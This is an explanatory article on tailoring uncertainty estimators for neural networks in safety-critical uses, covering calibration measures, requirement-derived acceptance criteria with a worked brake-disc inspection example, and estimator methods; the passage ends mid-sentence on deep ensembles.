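# Tailored uncertainty estimation for deep learning in safety-relevant applications

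## What an uncertainty estimator does and what tailoring changes

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning attaches to each output of a neural network a measure of how far a user can trust it. A neural network is a model with many numerical weights, often millions, which a training procedure fits to examples. It can return an answer (a diagnosis, a position, a label for an object in a photograph) with no reliable sign of whether the answer is right. An uncertainty estimator adds a probability, an interval or a score, which the surrounding system uses to decide whether to act, slow down, abstain or call a human. An engineer can use an estimator as published (a standard estimator) or choose, adapt and test one against the requirements of a single application (a tailored estimator). In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) argue for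 tailoring because each standard technique has its own mix of strengths and weaknesses and no application needs exactly that mix.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated landing system in which a network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image. A solver then estimates the aircraft position and orientation from which the real corners, whose coordinates are known, would appear at those pixels. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Without an uncertainty attached, a position estimate computed from that image looks the same as an accurate one.

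So the network also returns a standard deviation, in pixels, for each corner coordinate. The solver gives less weight to corners with large standard deviations. A separate check measures the mismatch that remains after the fit, in standard deviations, and the system rejects the image if it is too large. Misplaced corners make it too large because no physically possible position fits both them and the correct corners.

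Aviation also counts a system as unavailable when the bound on its error exceeds the largest tolerable error (the alert limit), and the crew then falls back on other instruments. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) computes such a bound, called a "protection level", which the true error exceeds only with a specified small probability, even if one corner is wrong and the check has missed it. In the paper's simulation, at 2 kilometres from the runway, the bound along the flight path was over 700 metres when the solver had to find both position and orientation, and under 140 metres when another instrument supplied the orientation. The bound is proportional to the corners' standard deviations, so a network that outputs half the correct standard deviation halves the bound without changing the real error.

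### What comes out, and who uses it

For a classifier, which picks one label from a list, the estimator usually returns a probability for each label. For a network that predicts a quantity, the estimator returns an interval or a whole distribution. For example, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), which treats a similar landing system, draws an ellipse for each runway corner that should contain the true corner 95% of the time. Other estimators return only a score, which can't be read as a probability; a higher score means less trust in the prediction.

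Sicking and colleagues give two examples from other fields. In a factory, an image model judges whether a product's surface is undamaged and passes doubtful items to a human inspector. The aim is to automate as much as possible while letting fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant defective. In a hospital, a system might be allowed to output a segmentation of a CT scan (an outline of its structures) only if it is 99.5% certain of the result. Both estimators are active because their output changes what happens next, so they have to be right in each critical case. Being right on average may be enough for a passive estimator, which only logs information for later improvement.

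### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If haze smears a runway corner over five pixels, training on another thousand hazy images will not enable the network to identify the correct one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If a network has trained on very few images of snow-covered runways, training on more of them could reduce its uncertainty about snow.

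The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes for each input, and points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce it. For example, an infrared camera might capture the corner through the haze. The uncertainty in a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the same uncertainty would then be epistemic. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly calls the split a modelling convention.

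*Position* (2025) shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict even in a simple case. One common definition equates it with disagreement between models, while another counts the models that could plausibly explain the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use these two terms for more concepts than two terms can cover. These objections are mostly reasons not to trust the separate numbers an estimator may report for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The distinction still works reasonably well for choosing a remedy, since lack of knowledge calls for more suitable data and noise calls for a better sensor or an easier task.

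### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. This definition is too coarse for safety work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses OOD more broadly and separates three cases, using a traffic-sign detector for European cars as the example.

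A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions the system was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside that domain but appears in only a handful of training images. The model may also fail to learn a third sign that has enough training images, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings happen not to work for that sign.

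Each case needs a different remedy. The system can hand the Chinese sign to a fallback, and the developers can collect more images of the rare sign, but only a change to the model or its training will help with the unlearned sign. A detector that compares new inputs with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign. It has no basis for flagging the unlearned sign, which looks exactly like training data and is not OOD under the strict definition.

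Unfamiliarity can also come from a change in proportions. Under covariate shift the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation between input and correct output, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues' example is a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then run at night: a pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pictures are darker. (If the definition of a label changes instead, they speak of concept shift.)

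### Measures of quality

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a classifier it means

$$\Pr(\text{output correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of all outputs with a stated confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. If only 70% are, the estimator is overconfident by 10 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. The evaluator sorts $n$ outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

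$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

If a model produces 60 outputs at confidence 0.90, of which 48 are correct (0.80), and 40 at confidence 0.60, of which 26 are correct (0.65), its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn. A low value is also easy to obtain. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day because it lacks sharpness, meaning distributions as narrow as the facts allow.

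Coverage does for intervals and sets what calibration does for probabilities. With $C(x_i)$ the interval for input $x_i$ and $y_i$ the true value,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[y_i \in C(x_i)\bigr].$$

If 170 of 200 intervals contain the true value, coverage is 85%.
For intervals built to reach 90%, that is 5 points short.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores each output separately, by the probability that the estimator gave to what turned out to be true:

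$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 0.11.
A probability of 0.01 for it costs 4.61.

For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each term becomes $\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$. If the network misplaces a runway corner by 3 pixels, the term is 2.52 with $\sigma = 3$, 5.42 with $\sigma = 1$ and 3.17 with $\sigma = 9$. Understating the uncertainty threefold therefore raises the term much more than overstating it threefold, and Sicking and colleagues expect networks trained on this measure to err towards caution on average. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. It depends on both the quality of the estimator and the accuracy of the network, which makes a pass mark hard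 to set.

The last measure concerns ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. With $W$ the wrong outputs, $R$ the right ones and $u$ the score,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W||R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Bigr).$$

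Suppose two wrong outputs have uncertainty scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and three right ones have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong output scores higher in 5 of the 6 wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

An AUROC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The same formula measures how well a score separates unfamiliar from familiar inputs when OOD inputs replace $W$ and in-distribution inputs replace $R$. Dividing every score by ten leaves AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the scores are calibrated.

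### Calibrated on average, wrong at night

A hypothetical classifier judges whether a person is in the road ahead. It makes 900 judgements by day and 100 by night, and the estimator assigns each one a confidence of 0.90. The classifier is correct in 840 of the daytime judgements (93%) and 60 of the night-time ones (60%). Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches the stated confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. At night, however, a confidence of 0.90 implies 10 errors, and the classifier makes 40.

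Now compare a second estimator for the same judgements, one that attaches 0.933 by day and 0.60 by night.

| Measure | Always 0.90 | 0.933 by day, 0.60 by night |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| NLL | 0.325 | 0.288 |
| AUROC, wrong against right | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy at night | 30 points | 0 |

ECE does not distinguish between the two estimators. NLL and AUROC are both better for the second, which fits the finding of *Clustered Calibration* (2025) that ECE with fixed bins can misrank estimators where proper scoring rules do not. But the NLL of 0.325 in the first column does not show that the problem is at night, which requires computing NLL on the night images alone.

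Recalibrating the first estimator would not help either if the correction uses only the stated confidence, because it must map every 0.90 to the same new number. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) makes this point about inputs with identical scores and different error rates. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the subset. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes how errors of opposite sign offset each other in any average, and how checks on a few predefined groups can miss a poorly served group outside them.

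One answer, multicalibration, requires calibration on a large collection of subsets at once. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the corresponding error as

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - h(X))\,c(\phi(X,h))]\,\bigr|,$$

where $h(X)$ is the stated probability, $Y$ is 1 or 0 according to the outcome, $\phi$ stands for whatever features describe the case, and each function $c$ picks out one subset. If $c$ is 1 at night and 0 by day, the invented classifier scores 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The 30-point gap has shrunk to 3 because night images are a tenth of the total. A rare and dangerous subset therefore needs a much stricter limit than a common one, or a measurement of its own.

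Covariate shift exposes the hidden error. If the car starts driving at night half the time, accuracy falls to 77% while the stated confidence stays at 0.90, even though the network and its accuracy on each kind of image have not changed.

### What tailoring adapts to

The classifier's problem has two sources, and tailoring addresses both. One is the risk profile, which covers the kinds of error an application can make, how often each may occur and how serious each is. ECE, for example, weighs a missed pedestrian and needless braking equally. Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate uncertainty also depends on the application. In the landing system, larger standard deviations widen the protection level, which is cautious, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that too wide a bound makes the system unavailable too often. Larger standard deviations also shrink the mismatch that the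 fault check is meant to detect, so more faulty images pass. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this effect but recommend slight underconfidence because they say it keeps the check sensitive, although their own test implies the opposite.

The choice of outcome is also part of the risk profile. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* describes a health-care score that was approximately calibrated for patients' costs across racial groups. Because Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, the score understated their need for care, and an audit against costs could not have detected this.

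The other source is the data distribution, meaning which inputs the application will meet and how often. Sicking and colleagues observe that an estimator typically has to work on a wider range of inputs than the network it monitors, since its warnings matter most where the network fails. Valentin and colleagues expect their standard deviations to be calibrated only on data to which the network generalises well, and warn of severe, high-confidence errors elsewhere. The case for tailoring therefore depends on whether standard estimators fail on inputs unlike their training data, and whether an estimator fitted to one application does better on such inputs, including those nobody foresaw while fitting it.

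## Turning an application's risks into testable requirements

The demands on an uncertainty estimator usually arrive as ordinary sentences. An automated car, to take an example from Sicking and colleagues, should "contribute to defensive driving and compliance with the traffic law". Nobody can test an estimator against that sentence. Sicking and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the carmaker Volkswagen, propose a framework for turning such sentences into criteria that an estimator either meets or misses. It has five steps:

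1. Collect what the application needs from the estimator, and state the inputs on which the estimator has to work.
2. Turn these needs into acceptance criteria.
3. Choose or build an estimator that seems able to meet them.
4. Decide for each criterion how deeply to test, and where to concentrate.
5. Write the test cases, run them and combine the results into a verdict.

After a failed test, the engineers may change the test, the testing strategy or the estimator. They account for the application's risks in steps 1 and 2, so a mistake in either step affects the verdict.

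The framework is a conceptual proposal, and Sicking and colleagues report no experiment showing that teams build better estimators with it. No application of all five steps appears to have been published since, nor any critique. Sicking's later dissertation, *On Modeling and Assessing Uncertainty Estimates in Neural Learning Systems* (2023), proposes data-driven tests for estimators, including tests for worst cases and rare cases, which fill in part of steps 4 and 5. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) still found that practitioners lacked a comprehensive taxonomy of uncertainties and a systematic way to compare methods, so the framework had probably not become common practice by then. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) comes closest to a worked example of step 2. It tests a numerical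 limit on the errors of a system that finds cars in laser scans, though it does not cite the framework.

This is an invented version of the paper's factory example. A plant makes brake discs. A camera photographs each disc, and a network classifies it as sound or defective. If the network classifies a disc as sound and the estimator's uncertainty is low enough, the line passes the disc for shipping. A human inspector checks the rest and ships or scraps each one. One disc in a hundred is defective, and the plant may ship at most one defective disc for every 10,000 it produces.

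### Questions to settle first

The plant's estimator is active, since its output decides where a disc goes. Sicking and colleagues suggest that a slight overestimate of uncertainty may be welcome as a safety margin for an active estimator. At the plant, that margin would require extra inspections.

The next step is to identify the errors that the estimator guards against. The line can pass a cracked disc, which may lead to a brake failure, or it can send a sound disc to the inspector, which takes a minute of the inspector's time. The plant therefore needs a separate limit for each error.

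What the engineers can build depends on their access to the network. While the network is still in development, they can change its structure or training objective to add an estimator. If the network is finished, or its supplier keeps the weights secret, they can only use calculations on its inputs and outputs, such as the entropy of the class probabilities (a measure of how evenly the network spreads probability over the labels). Secret weights also rule out any test that requires inspecting the inside of the network.

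In larger systems, the network is one of several components that run in sequence. A car may use one model to detect a pedestrian, a second to place the pedestrian in a three-dimensional scene and a third to predict the pedestrian's path. If the second model is a black box that can't take uncertainty as an input, Sicking and colleagues suggest passing the first model's uncertainty directly to the third, perhaps with a margin added for the black box itself.

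The required granularity and speed depend on what uses the estimate. A segmentation network labels every pixel, while a motion planner may need only one number per object. In the plant, one number per disc is enough for sorting, though a map of uncertain regions would show the inspector where to look. The estimator does not always have to run at the same rate as the network, and in some systems it can run only when the input changes. In the plant, however, it has to keep up with the line. If a disc moves on every two seconds, an estimate that takes three seconds is useless, so the requirement has to limit the maximum time per estimate as well as the average.

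### The estimator's own operational design domain

The network's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its answers should be right. The estimator should assess the network's answers correctly over a wider domain, because its warnings matter most where the network fails.

Suppose the plant's network was trained on clean, dry discs from one foundry, under working lamps. Its estimator should also cover a failing lamp, a smeared lens, an oil film and discs from a new foundry. The network may misjudge discs in those conditions, and when it does, the estimator has to report high uncertainty so that the discs go to the inspector. Hodge and colleagues add that safety guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside a system's domain, and that in a complex environment it is hard to notice when the system has left that domain. The estimator's domain should therefore include the transition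 out of the network's domain, for instance a lens that gets dirtier over a week.

Sicking and colleagues recommend describing the domain in two ways and comparing the results. Engineers first set limits on named dimensions, such as brightness, disc diameter and amount of dirt. Separately, they collect scenarios inside the domain, outside it or on its border. Someone in the plant might list condensation on cold discs on winter mornings. If none of the named dimensions covers moisture, the first description has a gap.

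Neither technique makes the description complete. Two photographs can match in brightness, diameter and dirt and still differ in some pattern of pixels that affects the network but has no name. A wider domain is also harder to test, because data are scarcest in the added part. It still needs a stated boundary, because nobody can test a requirement that covers every possible input.

### Ten categories of requirement

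Once the purpose and domain are settled, the engineers sort their requirements into categories. Sicking and colleagues propose ten, partly as a checklist for finding requirements nobody has stated yet.

| Category | What the engineers would ask for |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Uncertainties match the actual errors over a whole dataset |
| Local calibration | The match also holds for each input, or in practice for small groups of inputs |
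| Ability to solve downstream tasks | The uncertainty separates the cases that the next step has to treat differently |
| Argumentative substantiation | Theory and many experiments support the method |
| Attribution to type of uncertainty | The estimator reports aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately |
| Applicability to large networks | The method works for networks with millions of weights |
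| Minimal overhead | It adds little computing time and storage |
| Minimal trade-offs | It costs little accuracy and harms no other safety property |
| Technical simplicity | It needs few changes to the network, the code or the training data |
| Application-specific requirements | Anything else, such as higher uncertainty for pedestrians who are partly hidden |

The first three categories concern the quality of the estimates, and local calibration is the strictest of them. Sicking and colleagues write that it implies both overall calibration and the ability to solve downstream tasks. The second implication holds only to the extent that inputs differ in their chance of error. If the network were equally likely to be wrong about every disc, a perfect estimator would return the same number for each one, and the line could not use that number to sort them.

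The plant depends mainly on the third category. It needs the estimator to give misjudged defective discs a higher uncertainty than correctly judged sound ones. If every stated uncertainty is too low by the same factor, the engineers can correct for this by moving the cut-off, as long as the factor stays the same in operation. A hospital that shows the stated probability to a doctor could not correct for it so easily, because the doctor will read the number as it stands.

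Some requirements, such as substantiation, can be written as criteria in words, but others have to be translated into numbers, which always leaves something out. Sicking and colleagues advise having several people from different fields write criteria independently, so that one person's list covers the gaps in another's.

### The three parts of an acceptance criterion

For each requirement that needs numbers, Sicking and colleagues write one or more acceptance criteria in the form

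$$(\text{data specification},\ \text{quality measure},\ \text{threshold}).$$

The data specification describes the situations that matter for the requirement. Suppose an automated car may overtake a cyclist only if it predicts with high certainty that the gap will stay at least one metre throughout. Each image should then contain at least one cyclist, usually close to the car and usually on an urban street. Good calibration over all traffic images would be weak evidence, since most may contain no cyclist. To complete the criterion, an engineer might require that the true gap fall below the predicted lower bound in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. Testers later pick the actual images to match the specification.

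### Choosing the measure

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time. One estimator always outputs a confidence of 0.98, and another always outputs 0.82. Both are off by 8 percentage points, so each has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.409 for the overconfident estimator and 0.350 for the underconfident one. An estimator that always outputs 0.90 has an NLL of 0.325, so the 8-point error raises the NLL by 0.084 when it is overconfidence and by 0.025 when it is underconfidence.

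For predictions of a quantity, the difference can be much larger, because the NLL grows roughly with $1/\sigma^2$ when the stated standard deviation $\sigma$ is too small and only with $\log\sigma$ when it is too large. NLL also has no upper limit, so a few disastrous outputs can dominate it, while they barely change the ECE of a large dataset. ECE may suit a passive estimator that has to be right on average, while NLL suits an application in which overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence.

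Both measures are averages. Expected tail loss (ETL) looks only at the worst outputs:

$$\text{ETL}_q = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L \mid L \ge \ell_q\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the loss of a single output, for instance its NLL, and $\ell_q$ is the level that only a share $q$ of the outputs reach. Take two estimators with 1,000 outputs each and a mean NLL of 0.10, so that the losses add up to 100 in both cases. For one of them the ten worst outputs contribute 30, and for the other they contribute 90. The ETL for the worst 1% is then 3 for the first estimator and 9 for the second. A loss of 3 means that the estimator gave the truth a probability of about 0.05, and a loss of 9 means a probability of about 0.0001. The drawback is that this comparison rests on ten outputs each, so a tail measure needs a large test set.

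Engineers should also avoid judging an estimator only by the measure they trained it on. A network trained to minimise NLL may perform poorly on whatever NLL doesn't capture, and Sicking and colleagues recommend checking it with a second measure such as ECE. They also warn that the standard versions of most such measures assume Gaussian errors, an assumption engineers have to verify for their own system.

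The brake-disc plant's limit applies to defective discs that ship, so its engineers do better to count those than to use any of these general measures as the main one. Whether a disc ships depends on which side of the cut-off it falls. An estimator can improve its NLL by becoming more certain about sound discs that the line was already passing, which doesn't change how many defective discs ship. The general measures are still useful for finding out why an estimator fails.

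### The brake-disc criterion

Of 10,000 discs, 100 are defective and 1 of those may ship. If the inspector misses nothing, a defective disc can ship only because the line passed it automatically. The line may therefore pass at most 1 of the 100 defective discs. In full, the criterion reads:

- **Data specification:** defective discs from the running line, photographed anywhere in the network's own domain, with each type of defect in its usual proportion. None of the images come from the data that the engineers used to train the network or to set the cut-off.
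- **Quality measure:** the share of these discs that the line passes without inspection.
- **Threshold:** at most 1%.

Real inspectors miss some defects. Let $d$ be the share of discs that are defective, $b$ the permitted number of defective discs shipped per disc produced, $r$ the share of defective discs that the line passes automatically, and $m$ the share of the defective discs reaching the inspector that the inspector misses. The plant meets its limit if

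$$d\,\bigl[\,r + (1-r)\,m\,\bigr] \le b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \le \frac{b/d - m}{1-m}.$$

With $d = 0.01$ and $b = 0.0001$, the budget for automatic passing shrinks quickly.

| Defective discs that the inspector misses | Defective discs that the line may pass automatically |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.2% | 0.80% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 0.9% | 0.10% |
| 1.0% | 0 |

If the inspector misses more than 1% of defective discs, the plant cannot meet the requirement. At a 2% miss rate, the plant would ship two defective discs in 10,000 even if the inspector checked every disc, so no uncertainty estimator could help. The plant would need a second inspector, a better casting process or a different limit.

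The share $m$ also depends on the estimator. If the estimator sends the inspector ten times as many discs, the inspector has a tenth of the time for each and may miss more. The plant should measure $m$ under the workload the estimator will produce.

The threshold also assumes that 1% of discs are defective. If that rate rises to 3%, an estimator that passes 1% of defective discs will let through three defective discs in every 10,000 produced, even if the inspector makes no mistakes. The plant can monitor the defect rate and tighten the cut-off when it rises, or it can set the threshold for the worst rate it expects. For a worst rate of 3%, the threshold would be 0.33% of defective discs.

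Another criterion covers the part of the estimator's domain where the network may fail. It applies the same measure and 1% limit to defective discs photographed with a failing lamp, a smeared lens or an oil film, or from the new foundry. Each condition needs its own test. Hodge and colleagues note that detecting out-of-distribution inputs can itself serve as an acceptance criterion. For the plant, however, detecting a smeared lens matters only if the discs photographed through it then reach the inspector.

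### Thresholds copied from the system to a component

An engineer might copy the plant's limit and require the line to pass at most 1 in 10,000 defective discs. If the inspector is perfect, that is a hundred times stricter than necessary, and the line might meet it only by having almost every disc inspected. In other systems a copied threshold is too lax, for instance when several components share a single limit and each is allowed all of it.

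Hodge and colleagues describe the usual remedy: analyse how each component can contribute to a hazard, and derive its requirements from that analysis. Sicking and colleagues say this step is inevitably qualitative for a long chain of models. Pai (2025) demonstrates in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that it can be quite exact for a short one.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system uses a sign detector without an uncertainty estimator, but the derivation would work the same way for an estimator. A fault tree, which traces a failure of the system back to failures of its parts, limits missed signs to $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. An average flight encounters two such signs, so Pai halves this limit to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

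The detector sees each sign in 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent,

$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This equals the budget at $p \approx 0.124$, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. Copying the system's threshold would have required a miss rate of 0.0002 per image, which is 500 times stricter.

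The weak point is the assumption that misses in different images are independent. Consecutive images of one sign look much alike, so a detector that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. Pai acknowledges this but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the system on real, correlated image sequences.

That defence works only if they also test the budget over whole sequences, because a detector can meet the per-image limit and still exceed the budget. In the extreme case, a detector misses a given sign either in all 12 images or in none. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, it then fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. The per-image limit is a reasonable target for training the detector, but it can't replace the requirement Pai derived it from.

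### Criteria that an estimator can meet for the wrong reason

Sicking and colleagues ask engineers to check whether an estimator could meet every criterion and still fail to serve the requirement's purpose, which they compare to "hacking" a reward in reinforcement learning. Used alone, the 1% limit for brake discs fails this check, because the line could meet it by passing no discs automatically, which would save no work.

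The plant therefore needs a second criterion, such as passing at least 80% of sound discs without inspection. Of 10,000 discs a day, the inspector would then receive at most 1,980 sound ones and about 99 defective ones. If no estimator can meet both criteria, the plant learns before installation that its goals conflict.

Patel and Jung found this failure in recorded driving data. They trained sets of four networks to find cars in point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a cut-off, for example because the four networks disagree about the car's position. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and averaged over all frames.

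A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero in that average, so a system that accepts detections in fewer than 1% of frames meets a 1% limit even if all of them are wrong. The experiments came close to this case. When Patel and Jung chose a cut-off in one condition and used it in another, the cut-offs that still met the limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in one case almost none. Each rejected correct detection is a car missing from the motion planner's input. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument also needs a target for missed objects, and that every result should come with the share of correct detections kept.

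A loose data specification causes a different kind of failure. Suppose 5% of the plant's defective discs have hairline cracks and the rest have scratches and pores. The line could pass 20% of the cracked discs and still meet the 1% limit, because 20% of 5% is 1%. If cracks are the defects that make brakes fail, they need their own criterion.

Conditions can hide errors in the same way as defect types. Patel and Jung selected a cut-off in clear weather to keep wrong detections within a limit of 10%. It gave 9% wrong detections in clear weather but 17% in rain. The AUROC did not reveal this problem, as it was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. More of the detections in rain were wrong to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames. An engineer who had chosen AUROC as the quality measure would have approved the estimator for rain.

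The evidence for the effect of rain itself is weak. There were only 24 rainy recordings, and they also differ from the others in location and traffic. Frames within one recording resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of their 240 comparisons were conclusive, and none of those showed that a limit was exceeded.

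This bears on how strict a threshold a plant or a carmaker can usefully write down. To show that an error rate is below a limit $\alpha$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, a tester needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent cases without a single error. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this gives 299, and the larger of the two public datasets in the study has 150 recordings for validation. The brake-disc plant would need 299 defective discs, none of them passed automatically, which at a defect rate of 1% means about 30,000 discs of production. If the inspector misses 0.9% of defects and the budget falls to 0.1%, the plant needs roughly ten times as many. Discs from one faulty casting batch also resemble each other much as frames from one recording do, so a hundred discs with the same flaw may count for little more than one.

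## Choosing an estimator

Once the acceptance criteria are written, the engineers can look for an estimator that might meet them. Some methods estimate uncertainty from the output of one network, and others from the disagreement between several networks or the distance between a new input and the training data. Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors. The information a method uses largely determines what it can detect and what resources it needs.

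### One network's own output

A classifier's last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each label $k$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides them by a constant $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

An ordinary network uses a temperature of $T = 1$. After training, the engineers pick the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. If the brake-disc network scores a disc 4 for "sound" and 0 for "defective", the probability of "sound" is 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.88 at $T = 2$. Changing $T$ never changes the top label, so accuracy stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg call temperature scaling a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation, but say it improves calibration only in-distribution.

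With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of the discs unchanged, so it can't help the plant pass fewer defective discs while passing the same number of sound ones.

To estimate a quantity such as the gap between a car and a cyclist, the network can output a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the Gaussian they define. Among training cases that look alike to the network, this loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared error, so the variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. On an unfamiliar input, the network extrapolates both outputs, and the variance may be as wrong as the mean. Predicting the variance adds almost no computing time, but Sicking and colleagues note in their tailoring framework that fitting the mean and variance together typically reduces accuracy somewhat, at least on the training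 data.

Evidential networks try to capture both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. For $K$ labels, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each, and

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad A = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{A}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{A}.$$

The $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of label probabilities, and $u$ measures the lack of evidence. If the brake-disc network outputs 9 units of evidence for each label, both probabilities are 0.5 and $u$ is 0.1, so the disc is a familiar but ambiguous case. If it outputs no evidence for either label, both probabilities are still 0.5, but $u$ is 1.

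No training label specifies how much evidence the model should assign to an image. Its scale depends heavily on a penalty in the loss that limits the evidence, and Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to this penalty and overconfidence far from the training data as weaknesses of the method. Prior networks, a variant, counter this overconfidence by training on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. This helps to the extent that those examples resemble the inputs the system later receives. Posterior networks instead estimate how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

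Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested a basic evidential network and a posterior network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a task where classifiers could abstain on their most uncertain images, both networks were less accurate on the remaining images than a plain classifier with softmax probabilities. They were also among the worst at recognising images very unlike the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the evidential family medium to high at this second task, but their evidence is the paper that introduced posterior networks. The newer test is a reason to ask for results on the application's own data before choosing an evidential estimator.

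### Disagreement between networks

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, originally to stop the network from memorising its training data. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on in operation. The system runs the same input through $N$ random sub-networks $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and computes

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} f_s(x), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\bigl(f_s(x)-\hat\mu\bigr)^2.$$

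Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein dropout*, point out what ordinary training does to this spread. For one training example, the expected squared error over all sub-networks is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_s(x)-y)^2\bigr] = (\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Training reduces both terms, so the sub-networks' predictions become similar on the training data, however noisy the data are. The spread of these predictions therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, and engineers have to add a constant for noise, tuned to each dataset. They can also give the network a variance output and combine the two methods.

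The sub-networks in Monte Carlo dropout share most of their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method usually underestimates epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The dropout rate is also hard to choose because it affects both how well the network learns and how large its uncertainty estimates are.

A deep ensemble avoids the sharing. The engineers train $M$ networks separately from different random starting weights, often five, and each outputs its own mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. Separate training runs tend to end in quite different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. On unfamiliar inputs these solutions can disagree. The total variance splits into two parts:

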